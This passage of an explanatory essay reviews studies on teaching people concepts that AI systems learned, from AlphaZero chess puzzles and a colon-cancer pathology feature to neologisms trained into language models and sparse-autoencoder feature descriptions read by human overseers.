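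All four players hold or have held world championship titles. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess website Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but the published scores are anonymous. Each player worked on three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept without help, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers randomly chose which puzzles came before the teaching and which came after, and did not tell the players which puzzles shared a concept.

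| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Every player improved. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error is too small for these numbers. With eight rises, three ties, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across concepts can't be lower than about 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still evidence of improvement, but much weaker evidence than the reported standard error implies. The calculation also treats the concepts as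 independent, although only four people solved the puzzles.

A larger problem is that the players had no comparison group. The student program had been compared with one that studied random positions, but no grandmaster studied random positions or went without teaching. The later puzzles may have been easier by chance, which can happen with only 12 of them. Players may also have learned more generally that the answers in this experiment tend to be strange-looking moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it less likely with players who look for such moves all the time. Since each player studied different concepts, a partial control would have been easy to add by having players also solve puzzles on a concept that only someone else had studied.

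It is also uncertain whether what the grandmasters learned was a concept. In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first put it elsewhere, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's position, so White could profitably give up the queen a few moves later. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before studying this concept and two of four afterwards.

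The Lichess blogger doubts that the player lacked the idea. Without the pawn's advance, the same queen sacrifice leaves Black much better, so whether it works depends on a small detail several moves ahead. The blogger thinks people often know a concept and notice it in a position but reject the move because they miss something in their calculations. AlphaZero finds the move because it calculates better.

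The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right because it only counted correct moves. Someone can recognise an idea and still choose the wrong move, or find the right move without seeing what it has in common with the other correct moves. A more direct test would be to show players new positions and ask which ones belong with the examples they had studied. This would also show whether people can see the positions as a category at all. Schut and colleagues concede that it is not immediately clear what their two published examples of this concept share.

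Top players found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying its examples, without being given any names or explanations. It is unknown whether weaker players could do the same, and Schut and colleagues suspect that such players might need a different kind of teaching.

### Tumour cells next to fat

Medical images allow a more direct test, because someone can check a learner's answer about whether a feature is present. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) used slides from 3,652 cases to develop a model that predicts survival. It learned from the slides and the patients' outcomes, and nobody specified which features it should use.

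The facts that doctors already record, such as how far the tumour has spread and how abnormal its cells look, explained only 18% of the variation in the model's risk scores. To find out what else affected the scores, Wulczyn and colleagues used a second model, which measures how similar two images look, to sort small patches of the slides into 200 groups. Together, the amounts of each kind of patch explained 73% to 80% of the variation.

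The group of patches with by far the highest risk scores showed small clusters of abnormal tumour cells next to fat, which the researchers named the tumour adipose feature, or TAF. A tumour touching fat has grown deeper into the bowel wall, and doctors already record that depth. TAF still predicted survival among tumours in the same depth category, so the recorded depth doesn't fully explain the link.

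Wulczyn and colleagues could then measure how well the amount of TAF alone predicted survival. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is roughly the chance that a patient who died of the cancer within five years had a higher risk score than one who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

| Patients | Full model | Amount of TAF alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,239 cases from 1984–2007 | 0.698 | 0.661 |
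| 738 cases from 2008–2013 | 0.686 | 0.682 |

A single feature therefore kept most of the model's predictive power, and in the later cases nearly all of it. The model's predictions were only moderately accurate, so there was less accuracy to lose than with a near-perfect model. A computer measured the feature, so the table shows how well it predicts but not whether people can use it.

Five people tried to identify TAF in 200 patches. The two anatomic pathologists, who specialise in examining tissue, scored 87% and 90.5%, and the other three scored between 90% and 95.5%. Years of looking at tumours evidently gave no advantage, which suggests that the feature is easy to see once someone knows to look for it.

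Judging a whole case is harder than judging a patch. *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which two pathologists learned TAF by discussing example patches, viewing the feature at several magnifications and agreeing on how to classify some practice cases. They then used an ordinary microscope to examine glass slides from 258 patients at an Italian hospital, without knowing the patients' outcomes. Each rated TAF independently as absent, present in one place, present in several places or widespread.

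They gave the same rating in 72% of cases. When the question was only whether TAF was widespread, they agreed in 90%. Since most cases were not widespread, two people could agree often by chance, and researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If each pathologist randomly labelled a fifth of the cases "widespread", they would agree on 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of them. Observed agreement of 90% would then give a kappa of (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.69, the value L'Imperio and colleagues report. For comparison, they cite kappas of 0.23 to 0.28 for spotting tumour cells in blood or lymph vessels on standard slides, a sign pathologists have used for much longer.

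The ratings also predicted survival. During follow-up, patients with widespread TAF died at 1.87 times the rate of patients with none, after adjustment for cancer stage (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 2.85). Also adjusting for age, sex and several features of the tumour reduced the ratio to 1.79. Patients with TAF in one place or several had no higher death rate than those without it, although there were too few of them to rule out a difference. The pathologists therefore agreed best on the distinction that mattered most for prediction.

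L'Imperio and colleagues did not report how the model itself scored these 258 cases, so we can't tell how much predictive power was lost when people scored them instead. The human ratings kept some of it, in a different country and with different equipment. But both pathologists co-wrote the study and resolved their disagreements together before the survival analysis, so a single pathologist who learned TAF from a booklet might do worse.

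Pathologists also noticed a very similar feature without a machine. *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas*, or SARIFA, are places where tumour cells touch fat cells, with no supporting tissue in between. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* compares the two features and concludes that they were identified independently but are strikingly alike. Pathologists could therefore always see tumour cells next to fat on their slides, but most had no reason to think they mattered.

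The human version also had a clearer rule. A tumour counts as positive if it has one gland, or one cluster of at least five cells, directly surrounded by normal-looking fat. *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA)* reports kappas of 0.87 and 0.77 in two groups of patients and attributes this agreement to a simple definition that does not require estimating an amount. The patients and pathologists differed from those in the TAF study, so the higher agreement might have other causes. Still, the result suggests that after a machine has found a feature, it is worth having people redefine it in terms they can apply consistently.

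### Telling sex from the retina

Neural networks can tell whether a patient is male or female from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, which eye doctors normally can't do. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* cites AUCs of 0.93 and 0.97 for this task. Doctors have no medical need for the skill, since they already know the patient's sex, but it is a good test of teaching because the right answer is on record for every photograph and the learners start with no useful knowledge.

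Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used networks to identify differences between male and female retinas, then trained 26 ophthalmologists to recognise them. Before training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance or than 31 non-experts. Afterwards they did much better (*d* = 2.63).

The *d* of 2.63 measures the doctors' gain relative to how much people's scores vary. If scores had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, for example, it would mean a gain of about 13 points, enough to take someone from 50% to 63% correct. The doctors clearly learned something, but they could still be far behind a network with an AUC of 0.97.

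Earlier work described in the article on schoolchildren's eyes gives a reason to expect such a gap. It used only measurements eye specialists already understood, such as the angles of blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) and the colour around it. Female retinas had more oval discs on average and reflected more green and blue. A simple statistical model combining such measurements reached an AUC of about 0.78 in young adults. This is well above chance, so the measurements carry part of the information, but it is well below what the networks achieve.

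Some of the rest may consist of many weak clues. Suppose a photograph contains nine independent clues, each of which points to the right sex 60% of the time. Someone who learns one of them will be right 60% of the time. A program that goes with the majority of the nine will be right about 73% of the time, even though a person could see every clue it uses. A model's advantage may therefore come from combining features, in which case teaching people the best single feature will pass on only part of it. TAF seems to have been unusual because one feature accounted for nearly all of the advantage.

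The networks may also rely on signs that differ between groups of patients. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* reports good predictions of patients' sex from a fairly small set of photographs of diabetes-damaged eyes, and suggests that the disease may add differences between the sexes that healthy eyes lack. If so, a doctor trained on healthy eyes would miss those differences, and one trained only on diabetic eyes might look for signs that most patients don't have.

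### Naming what changed in a face

In the chess and medical studies, researchers chose the examples and then taught people. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, instead asked ordinary people to work out what a model had found. The model predicted whether judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, would jail defendants before trial. Using only the pixels of the mug shot, it accounted for up to half of the variation in the judges' decisions that an algorithm can predict.

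To find out what in the face mattered, the researchers used a second network to generate artificial faces. They altered one face step by step in the direction that changed the predicted risk of jail. This produced pairs of similar faces that the model scored very differently. They showed such pairs to people who knew nothing about how the model worked and asked how the two faces in each pair differed.

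One answer was that some faces looked "well groomed". According to Bocconi University's report on a presentation of the research, more than 30% of participants identified this difference. That is substantial agreement for an open question, although up to 70% did not mention it. Another difference was how heavy the face looked. Both features correlated with the judges' actual decisions, even after controlling for demographic characteristics and facial traits that psychologists had already studied. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that neither ordinary people nor experts already knew of these influences, even tacitly.

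"Well groomed" is an everyday English phrase, and anyone can sort faces by it, but people had not known that it helped to predict who went to jail. They lacked neither the word nor the ability to see the difference. The method would work less well for a property with no ready description, because participants could report only differences that they could put into words.

The two named features probably don't capture everything the model detected in a face. Participants may also have described a side effect of the alteration and missed the main change, so it matters that the features predicted real decisions as well as distinguishing artificial faces. Because judges made those decisions, someone who learns to see what the model detects learns what sways judges, not who ought to be in jail. That may be more valuable to a person checking such a system.

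### Overlooked or invisible

People learned to see TAF because it was in plain view and someone told them where to look. People don't always find a feature on their own. In 2022 Gaurav Malhotra, Marin Dujmović and Jeffrey Bowers had people and neural networks learn to sort unfamiliar objects. An object's shape indicated its category, but so did another property, such as a small coloured patch. The networks relied mainly on the other property, and did so more as it became a better guide. People concentrated on shape and overlooked many of the alternatives, even when these were more reliable. When neither shape nor other overall properties helped, people failed to learn the categories.

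The researchers call this feature blindness, but the term can mislead because a coloured patch is visible. People had strong expectations about what makes objects belong together, and feedback on their answers did not overcome those expectations. Practice with examples may therefore be a poor way to teach a feature that a network learned easily. Pointing the feature out is likely to work better, as it did when novices learned where to look on a day-old chick.

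Other features may be too faint for anyone to see. The usual example is adversarial images, which researchers design to make a network give a wrong answer. Some are photographs altered so slightly that they look unchanged, and others are patterns that look meaningless to people but that a network confidently labels as an object. If people could interpret such images, human and machine vision would be more alike than they appear.

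In 2019 Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone asked people to guess which label a machine had given to images of this kind, and people chose the machine's label more often than chance. In 2020 Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed the data and ran new experiments. They found much weaker agreement, which varied with the images and the design of the experiment, and no agreement for images made by some well-known methods. Choosing among a few suggested labels is much easier than naming an image unaided, so even the original results don't show that people saw what the network detected.

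Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues reported in 2023 that slight alterations to photographs nudged people's choices in the same direction as the network's, for instance when they had to say which of two altered photographs looked more like a cat. The effect was small but reliable. Human vision apparently registers some of these changes even though people don't notice them. Nobody could oversee a network by relying on this effect, however, because it shows up only when researchers average many answers.

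A teacher can find out which kind of difficulty a learner has before planning long training. If people can tell two examples apart once someone has pointed out the difference, they had only overlooked it, and the teacher now has to get them to look for it in new cases. If they still can't, exaggerating the difference may help, as it did for Japanese adults learning to hear "r" and "l". If they succeed only with exaggerated examples and stop improving as the examples become realistic, the difference is probably too small for them to perceive. More training is then not worth the effort, and they will need an instrument that measures the feature or an image that amplifies it.

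## Coining words for machine concepts

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess concepts never got names for them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people need such names to understand and control AI systems. They call for neologisms, new words for concepts that existing words do not pick out. So far, researchers have mostly taught new words to models and done little to test whether the words help people.

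### The case for new words

The argument assumes that people and machines divide up the world differently. One example comes from the 2016 match in which the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game surprised experts, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim suggest that it reflected a general pattern that people had not thought of and still don't understand. One move is weak evidence for this because better calculation could also explain it, as with AlphaZero.

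Familiar words can hide differences between human and machine concepts. In 2017 OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", a network unit whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The name encourages people to assume that the unit responds to exactly what they mean by sentiment, much as Whorf's imaginary listeners took "velocity" to mean intensity. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would write the name with a subscript M, for "machine", as a reminder that the match is partial.

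A new name is also risky, because labels can make people feel they understand more than they do. To see which risk is greater, researchers could show people the same unit under either name and ask them to predict how it will respond to new texts.

A good word also needs a useful level of abstraction. Nobody needs a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, while "thing" is too broad to convey much. By analogy, a word for a machine concept should convey less than a full account of the network's calculations but more than a record of its outputs. It should also combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse". For example, someone with a word for what a model treats as a good answer could ask for answers that are good in that sense but also short.

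Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim grant that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. They add that the concept must be within the learner's reach, an idea they take from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who wrote about what learners can do with help but not yet alone. A new word gives people a way to talk about a concept while they try to learn it, but it doesn't bring the concept within reach.

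### Whether existing words are enough

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim defend coining new words, though they accept that people may be able to describe any new concept by combining words they already have. They argue that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine with other words, and ask the reader to imagine having to describe a house every time instead of saying "house".

This reply supports a weaker claim than the one in their title. It shows that a short word is convenient, but not that people can't understand the concept without one. They also mention the Dutch *gezelligheid* and the Korean *jeong* as words with no concise English translation, yet they explain each in a single phrase that gives an English reader at least a rough idea.

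A concept can often have both a description and a new name. For example, "tumour adipose feature" is a new name, made of existing words, for something pathologists can describe and point to. The name saves time, but people learn the concept from the description and the example patches. When nobody can describe a concept, people have to learn what the coined word means entirely from examples.

It is unclear how often that happens. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), people named a model's concepts from lists of associated words, using 4.1 words per name on average. This suggests that ordinary phrases can describe many of these concepts, although a phrase that fits a list of words may still miss part of what the model responds to. The researchers also designed this model to be easy to interpret, so other models' concepts may be harder to name.

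New words take effort to learn, too. In *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues taught 30 people 15 made-up words, such as "watopo" and "pikuku", for coloured shapes. After two rounds of practice, people produced the right word only about 10% of the time. As with separate words for kinds of snow, a new word is worth learning only if people will use it often.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue against expecting the gap between human and machine concepts to shrink by itself as models improve. They point out that people still can't make sense of adversarial examples, and they say that systems with superhuman abilities will probably widen the gap. The second point is less certain than it sounds, because a system can also outperform people by applying familiar concepts faster and more consistently.

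Others would prefer a complete map of a network's internal mechanisms. Advocates of new words reply that biologists have mapped every connection in a small worm's nervous system and still don't understand how it works. That is a good reason to want some abstraction, but better descriptions could provide it too.

All these positions assume that people can understand what networks learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption Explanatory Optimism and present it as a conjecture in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). If the conjecture is false for some concept, people could still name the concept, but the name would not help them understand it.

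### Teaching a word to a model

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim first tested their idea on Gemma, a small Google language model. When they asked it to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always output 5 or 7. There was only about a 20% chance that any of 100 guesses matched a randomly chosen target. A new word trained to mean "varied" made its guesses much more diverse.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method more thoroughly in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added one new embedding, which they copied from an unrelated word such as "accurate" or "single". They then adjusted only that embedding and left the rest of the model unchanged, so the model behaved exactly as before whenever the new word was absent.

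Each concept had 2,100 training examples, based on 700 questions. Each question ended with "Give me a … answer", with the new word in the gap, and came with one answer that showed the concept and one ordinary answer. The examples contained no explanation of what the word meant.

Training adjusts the embedding to reduce a quantity called the loss. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, applied the same method to another model, Mistral 7B, and give a formula equivalent to this one:

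L = −ln σ(β[(ln *p*⁺ − ln *p*⁻) − (ln *p*₀⁺ − ln *p*₀⁻)]) − ln σ(β[ln *p*⁺ − ln *p*₀⁺])

Here *p*⁺ is the probability that the model gives the answer showing the concept, and *p*⁻ is the probability that it gives the ordinary answer. The subscript 0 marks these probabilities before training. The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Park and colleagues set the constant β to 0.2.

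Before training, both square brackets are zero, so the loss is 2 × ln 2, or about 1.39. Suppose training raises ln *p*⁺ by 5 and lowers ln *p*⁻ by 5. The first bracket becomes 10 and the second 5, so the loss falls to −ln σ(2) − ln σ(1), or about 0.44. The first term could also fall if both answers became less likely, as long as the ordinary one's log probability fell more. The second term discourages this because it falls only when the desired answer becomes more likely.

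The researchers then tested each word on 100 new questions. They measured how much of the gap it closed between the model's usual behaviour and the behaviour in the training examples:

gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (score of training examples − usual score)

For example, Gemma's answers averaged 42.9 sentences, while the examples for "single sentence" averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of that gap, bringing the average down to about two sentences. Across seven concepts, the new words closed 92% of the gap on average. That average was 70% when the researchers trained only on the answers that showed the concept, without the ordinary ones.

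### Asking the model what the word means

Gemma could also describe many of the words it had learned without being trained to, which Hewitt and colleagues call self-verbalization. In one version, they asked it for synonyms. In another, they asked it 12 open questions, such as what answers that fit the word are like, and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condense the replies into one instruction.

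A model can make up a definition, so the researchers checked each description with what they call plug-in evaluation. They removed the new word from the prompt, put the description in its place and measured how the answers changed. If the description captured what the word did, it should have had a similar effect:

| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
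| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

Scores above 100% mean that the answers went further than the training examples. Capping these scores at 100% would lower the average only to 90% for the new words and 78% for long descriptions. Single synonyms did much worse. Excluding the single-sentence concept, the first synonym closed only 15% of the gap on average.

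The long descriptions may have worked partly because of Gemini. When Gemma answered the questions about the word for using "like", it used "like" more often. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini detected this pattern and included it in the instruction. Gemini could also have inferred flattery or brevity from Gemma's writing style rather than from its explanation of the word.

A description can also work on a model and still mislead a person. The training examples for wrong answers contained factual errors or other serious flaws. The resulting description called for confused or unhelpful replies, often a random word or string of characters. It scored 127% because such replies are certainly wrong. But a person who read it would expect gibberish and might not recognise a fluent but mistaken answer as an example of the concept. Plug-in evaluation tests how a description affects a model,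 so it can't show whether the description would teach people the right concept.

### "Lack" and other odd synonyms

In an earlier, informal experiment, the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of a word it had learned from single-sentence answers. Gemma claimed that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and gave synonyms including "lack". According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the research, the team at first thought this was a failure.

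They then asked Gemma to "give me a lack answer" to various questions. Its answers fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes 65% of the gap. The word even shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. When asked for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu, Gemma gave little more than a list of three ingredients and the word "Repeat".

Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because they reliably change a model's behaviour in a way people would not expect. Not just any word has this effect, since "record", another synonym Gemma suggested for single-sentence answers, barely changed their length. But the claim that people would not understand "lack" this way depends on the researchers' own reaction. They could have asked people to guess what a "lack answer" was, and some might have said it was an answer with something missing.

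Some of the odd synonyms may come from the words whose embeddings were used to start the training, so they may reveal little about the new concepts. The embedding for wrong answers started as a copy of the one for "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "small", "tiny", "little" and "mini". The word for frequent use of "like" also started from "single" and produced "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". The word for short answers started from "accurate" and produced "exact" and "precise". Training the same concept from several starting words would show which synonyms appear regardless of the starting word.

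Researchers can also investigate a learned word by looking for ordinary words with similar embeddings. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) reports that a new symbol trained to make a model answer in French was closest to the word "French". A symbol trained to combine two instructions was not close to any ordinary word, even though English speakers use "and" for the same purpose. The researchers had trained this symbol to differ from the other symbols. The lack of a similar ordinary word therefore doesn't show that a concept is unfamiliar to people.

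### New words and plain instructions

Most of these concepts already have names. People can ask for a short or flattering answer in ordinary English, which is how the researchers created the training examples. These concepts are useful for testing the method because people can check the result, but they provide no evidence that existing vocabulary is inadequate.

For concepts like these, plain instructions can work at least as well. Park and colleagues trained one word for answers of under 50 words and another for answers suited to schoolchildren. They compared each with the instruction they had used to create its training examples:

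| | New word | Plain instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 95.5% | 94.8% |
| Answers for children | 69.2% | 85.7% |

New words also combined less well than the argument for them suggests. When Park and colleagues used both words in one prompt, the score for child-friendly answers fell from 69% to 23%. Hewitt and colleagues found that their words closed only 52% of the gap when a prompt contained two of them, although training with more varied sentences raised this to 76%.

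One concept came closer to being foreign to people. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for answers that Gemini would be more likely to give than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when it had learned the word, compared with 28% when it saw five examples in the prompt. It may partly have learned to be brief, since 63% of its answers were also short. But brevity can't be the whole explanation, because only 4% of answers were short when the researchers asked for ones that were both likely and full of numbers. The tests of self-description covered only the seven simpler concepts.

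The blog post acknowledges that nobody knows under what conditions models can describe what they have learned. They may be worse at describing concepts less closely tied to particular words, which are the concepts people would most need described.

### Tests with people

These experiments taught words to models, not to people. They came closest to teaching a person in the first paper, where Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim trained a word for answers that Gemma itself rated highly. From Gemma's responses to the word, they learned that it favoured effusive language and gave refusals low ratings. But they could have learned this without a new word, by reading the answers Gemma rated highest and lowest.

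Other researchers have tested whether people can pick up labels from a model during a conversation. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to use the shortest description that worked. The model then described one of four images while a person guessed which one, and each image came up five times. Over a game with photographs, the model's messages became 41% shorter while people's success rose by 16%. With tangrams, the messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. People also responded faster to this model than to others that did not shorten their messages.

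People can therefore learn quickly what a model's short labels refer to. But the labels were made of existing words, and listeners could see all four images and found out the right answer after every guess. They may have learned only which phrase went with which image. The game did not test whether they could apply a phrase to a new image, as an overseer would have to.

Such labels may also be of little use to anyone else. *From partners to populations* (2021) notes that labels two people develop together do not necessarily carry over to new partners. If one overseer develops a private vocabulary with a model, colleagues will have to learn it separately.

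Kouwenhoven and colleagues had fifteen people each play a similar game with a language model, Llama 3 70B, using made-up words for objects that varied in shape, colour and number. The listener picked the right object from four choices 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Pairs of people did better, reaching about 80% by the last round. The words that people and the model settled on were more like those of pairs of people than those of pairs of models, so the model seems to have done much of the adapting. English already has words for all the shapes, colours and numbers, so nobody had to learn a new distinction.

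Fluent explanations may not teach people much either. In *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) used a language model to explain logical rules that another system had learned. They concluded that the explanations were not enough to meet the standard for ultra-strong machine learning, which requires a machine to measurably improve people's performance by teaching them what it has learned.

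In *Position*, Ayonrinde (2025) argues that interpretability research should include teaching people a model's concepts. To test whether coined words help people learn these concepts, researchers could adapt the experiments with labelled aliens to features that people struggle to describe. They could add a group that reads a short description in ordinary English instead of learning a coined word. Everyone would then sort new examples and discuss difficult cases with a partner from the same group. If people with the coined word sorted no better but reached correct conclusions faster in discussion, the word would have helped them talk about the concept but not recognize it.

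## Describing model features to overseers

Coining and teaching a word for every concept in a large model would take far too long. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) searched Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet for as many as 34 million features at a time. Researchers therefore usually have a language model describe each feature in ordinary words. An overseer who reads such a description depends on several earlier steps, any of which can go wrong.

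### From activity to features

Many neurons in language models respond to unrelated things, so a single neuron is often a poor place to look for a concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. This is probably because the model has more features than neurons, and so represents each feature as a combination of neurons that overlaps with other combinations.

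A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It approximates the model's activations, *x*, as a sum of features:

*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is a fixed list of numbers that represents one feature, and each *f* is how active that feature is at the moment. The list *b* is the same for every text. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, give the quantity that training minimises:

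loss = Σ (*x*ⱼ − *x̂*ⱼ)² + λ Σ |*f*ᵢ|

The sum of squares is the reconstruction term, which grows as the approximation gets worse. The rest is the sparsity term, which penalizes using many features at once. Researchers set the strength of this penalty by choosing λ.

As an invented example, suppose that using one more feature at a strength of 0.4 would reduce the reconstruction term from 0.50 to 0.30. If λ is 0.2, the feature adds only 0.08 to the sparsity term, so using it lowers the loss. If λ is 0.8, it adds 0.32, so using it raises the loss. So whether researchers find a feature can depend on their settings as well as on the model.

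Bricken and colleagues turned the activity of 512 neurons into 4,096 features. One member of the team scored a sample of features and neurons for interpretability, without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could not even guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The scores are only one person's judgement, but the difference is large.

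### From features to descriptions

To describe a feature, researchers run a large collection of text through the model and save the passages that activate the feature most strongly. They mark the words where it was active and ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common. Another language model, the judge, then reads the description and predicts which new passages will activate the feature. The accuracy of those predictions determines the description's score. This held-out test measures whether the judge can use the description, not whether the overseer can.

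The score also depends on which passages the judge sees. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests, uses 14 passages for each feature. Ten are random, two are the strongest examples, and two are sampled in a way that favours strong examples. If none of the random passages activates the feature, a judge who always answers "no" is right on 10 of the 14, or 71%. A description that fits only the strongest examples can score even higher.

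*Group-SAE* (2024) describes two common versions of the test. In detection, the judge decides whether a whole passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, the judge decides whether the feature is active on particular highlighted words. The same description can do well on one and badly on the other. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a feature whose description scored 0.9 for fuzzing and 0.43 for detection. The judge agreed that the highlighted words fitted the description, but failed to recognise the same kind of passage without the highlighting. An overseer could easily make the same mistake, because a description that seems right when someone points to the relevant words may not help with the next case.

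Scores from different projects are hard to compare. According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), most of the variation in such scores comes from choices about how to run the procedure.

He and colleagues test a description by having a language model write new text that fits it and checking whether that text activates the feature. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of features, described one feature as coding syntax related to web development or programming instructions. A text written to fit that description did not activate the feature. He and colleagues' method produced a narrower description, about the programming language Dart, and a text based on it activated the feature strongly. The broad description was loosely accurate, since Dart is a programming language, but it would have led an overseer to expect the feature to activate on nearly any code.

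Features may get harder to describe as autoencoders grow. *FADE* (2025) suggests that larger autoencoders divide concepts more finely, so a slightly inaccurate description that would have worked for a broad feature can miss a narrow one completely.

### What a good-looking description can hide

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a feature is active in 1,000 texts from some collection, and its description is "requests to keep a secret". The description fits 95 of the 100 texts with the strongest activity but only 300 of all 1,000:

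| Texts in which the feature is active | Fit the description | Do not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Other 900 | 205 | 695 |
| All 1,000 | 300 | 700 |

An overseer who has seen only the strongest examples will expect the description to be right about 95% of the time. If the overseer investigates every text in which the feature is active, 700 of the 1,000 will be false alarms. Investigating only the strongest 100 avoids nearly all the false alarms but misses 205 of the 300 requests for secrecy that activated the feature.

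The table leaves out texts in which the feature was inactive. If the collection contains 1,200 requests for secrecy, the feature is inactive on 900 of them. An overseer who assumes that an inactive feature means no request for secrecy would miss three-quarters of the requests. Switching the feature off to make the model less secretive could also change how it handles the 700 texts unrelated to secrets.

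Bricken and colleagues argue that strong activity matters most because it has more effect on what the model writes. Suppose the average activity is 10 in the strongest 100 texts and 1 in the others, whether or not they fit the description. The total is then 100 × 10 + 900 × 1 = 1,900, of which texts that fit the description account for 95 × 10 + 205 × 1 = 1,155, or 61%. That is about twice 30%, but still far below 95%. They also acknowledge that their argument is less certain for models larger than the very simple one they studied.

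### The interpretability illusion in BERT

Google researchers found a related problem before sparse autoencoders became common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran sentences from four sources through BERT, an early language model, and looked at the ten that most activated each neuron they studied.

The sentences that most activated neuron 221 differed by source. Those from a question-and-answer website asked about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described events, such as a battle in 1940. Those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who saw only one source would have formed a clear and confident idea of what the neuron represented, which the other sources would have contradicted.

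Two people independently looked for patterns in each set of ten sentences. Both found one in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of sets chosen at random, so they weren't imagining patterns everywhere. But they also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random combinations of neurons, which nobody had any reason to think were meaningful. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four sources.

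Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to BERT representing similar sentences in similar ways, so the sentences that activate a neuron most are often alike for reasons unrelated to that neuron. Each dataset also covers only a narrow range of language. The annotators contributed too, because some reported patterns far more readily than others.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to find cleaner units than neurons, so these percentages don't apply to autoencoder features, though the method of checking still does. The held-out test should include text from other sources, because more text from the same source could have confirmed every wrong interpretation of neuron 221.

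### Weak activity

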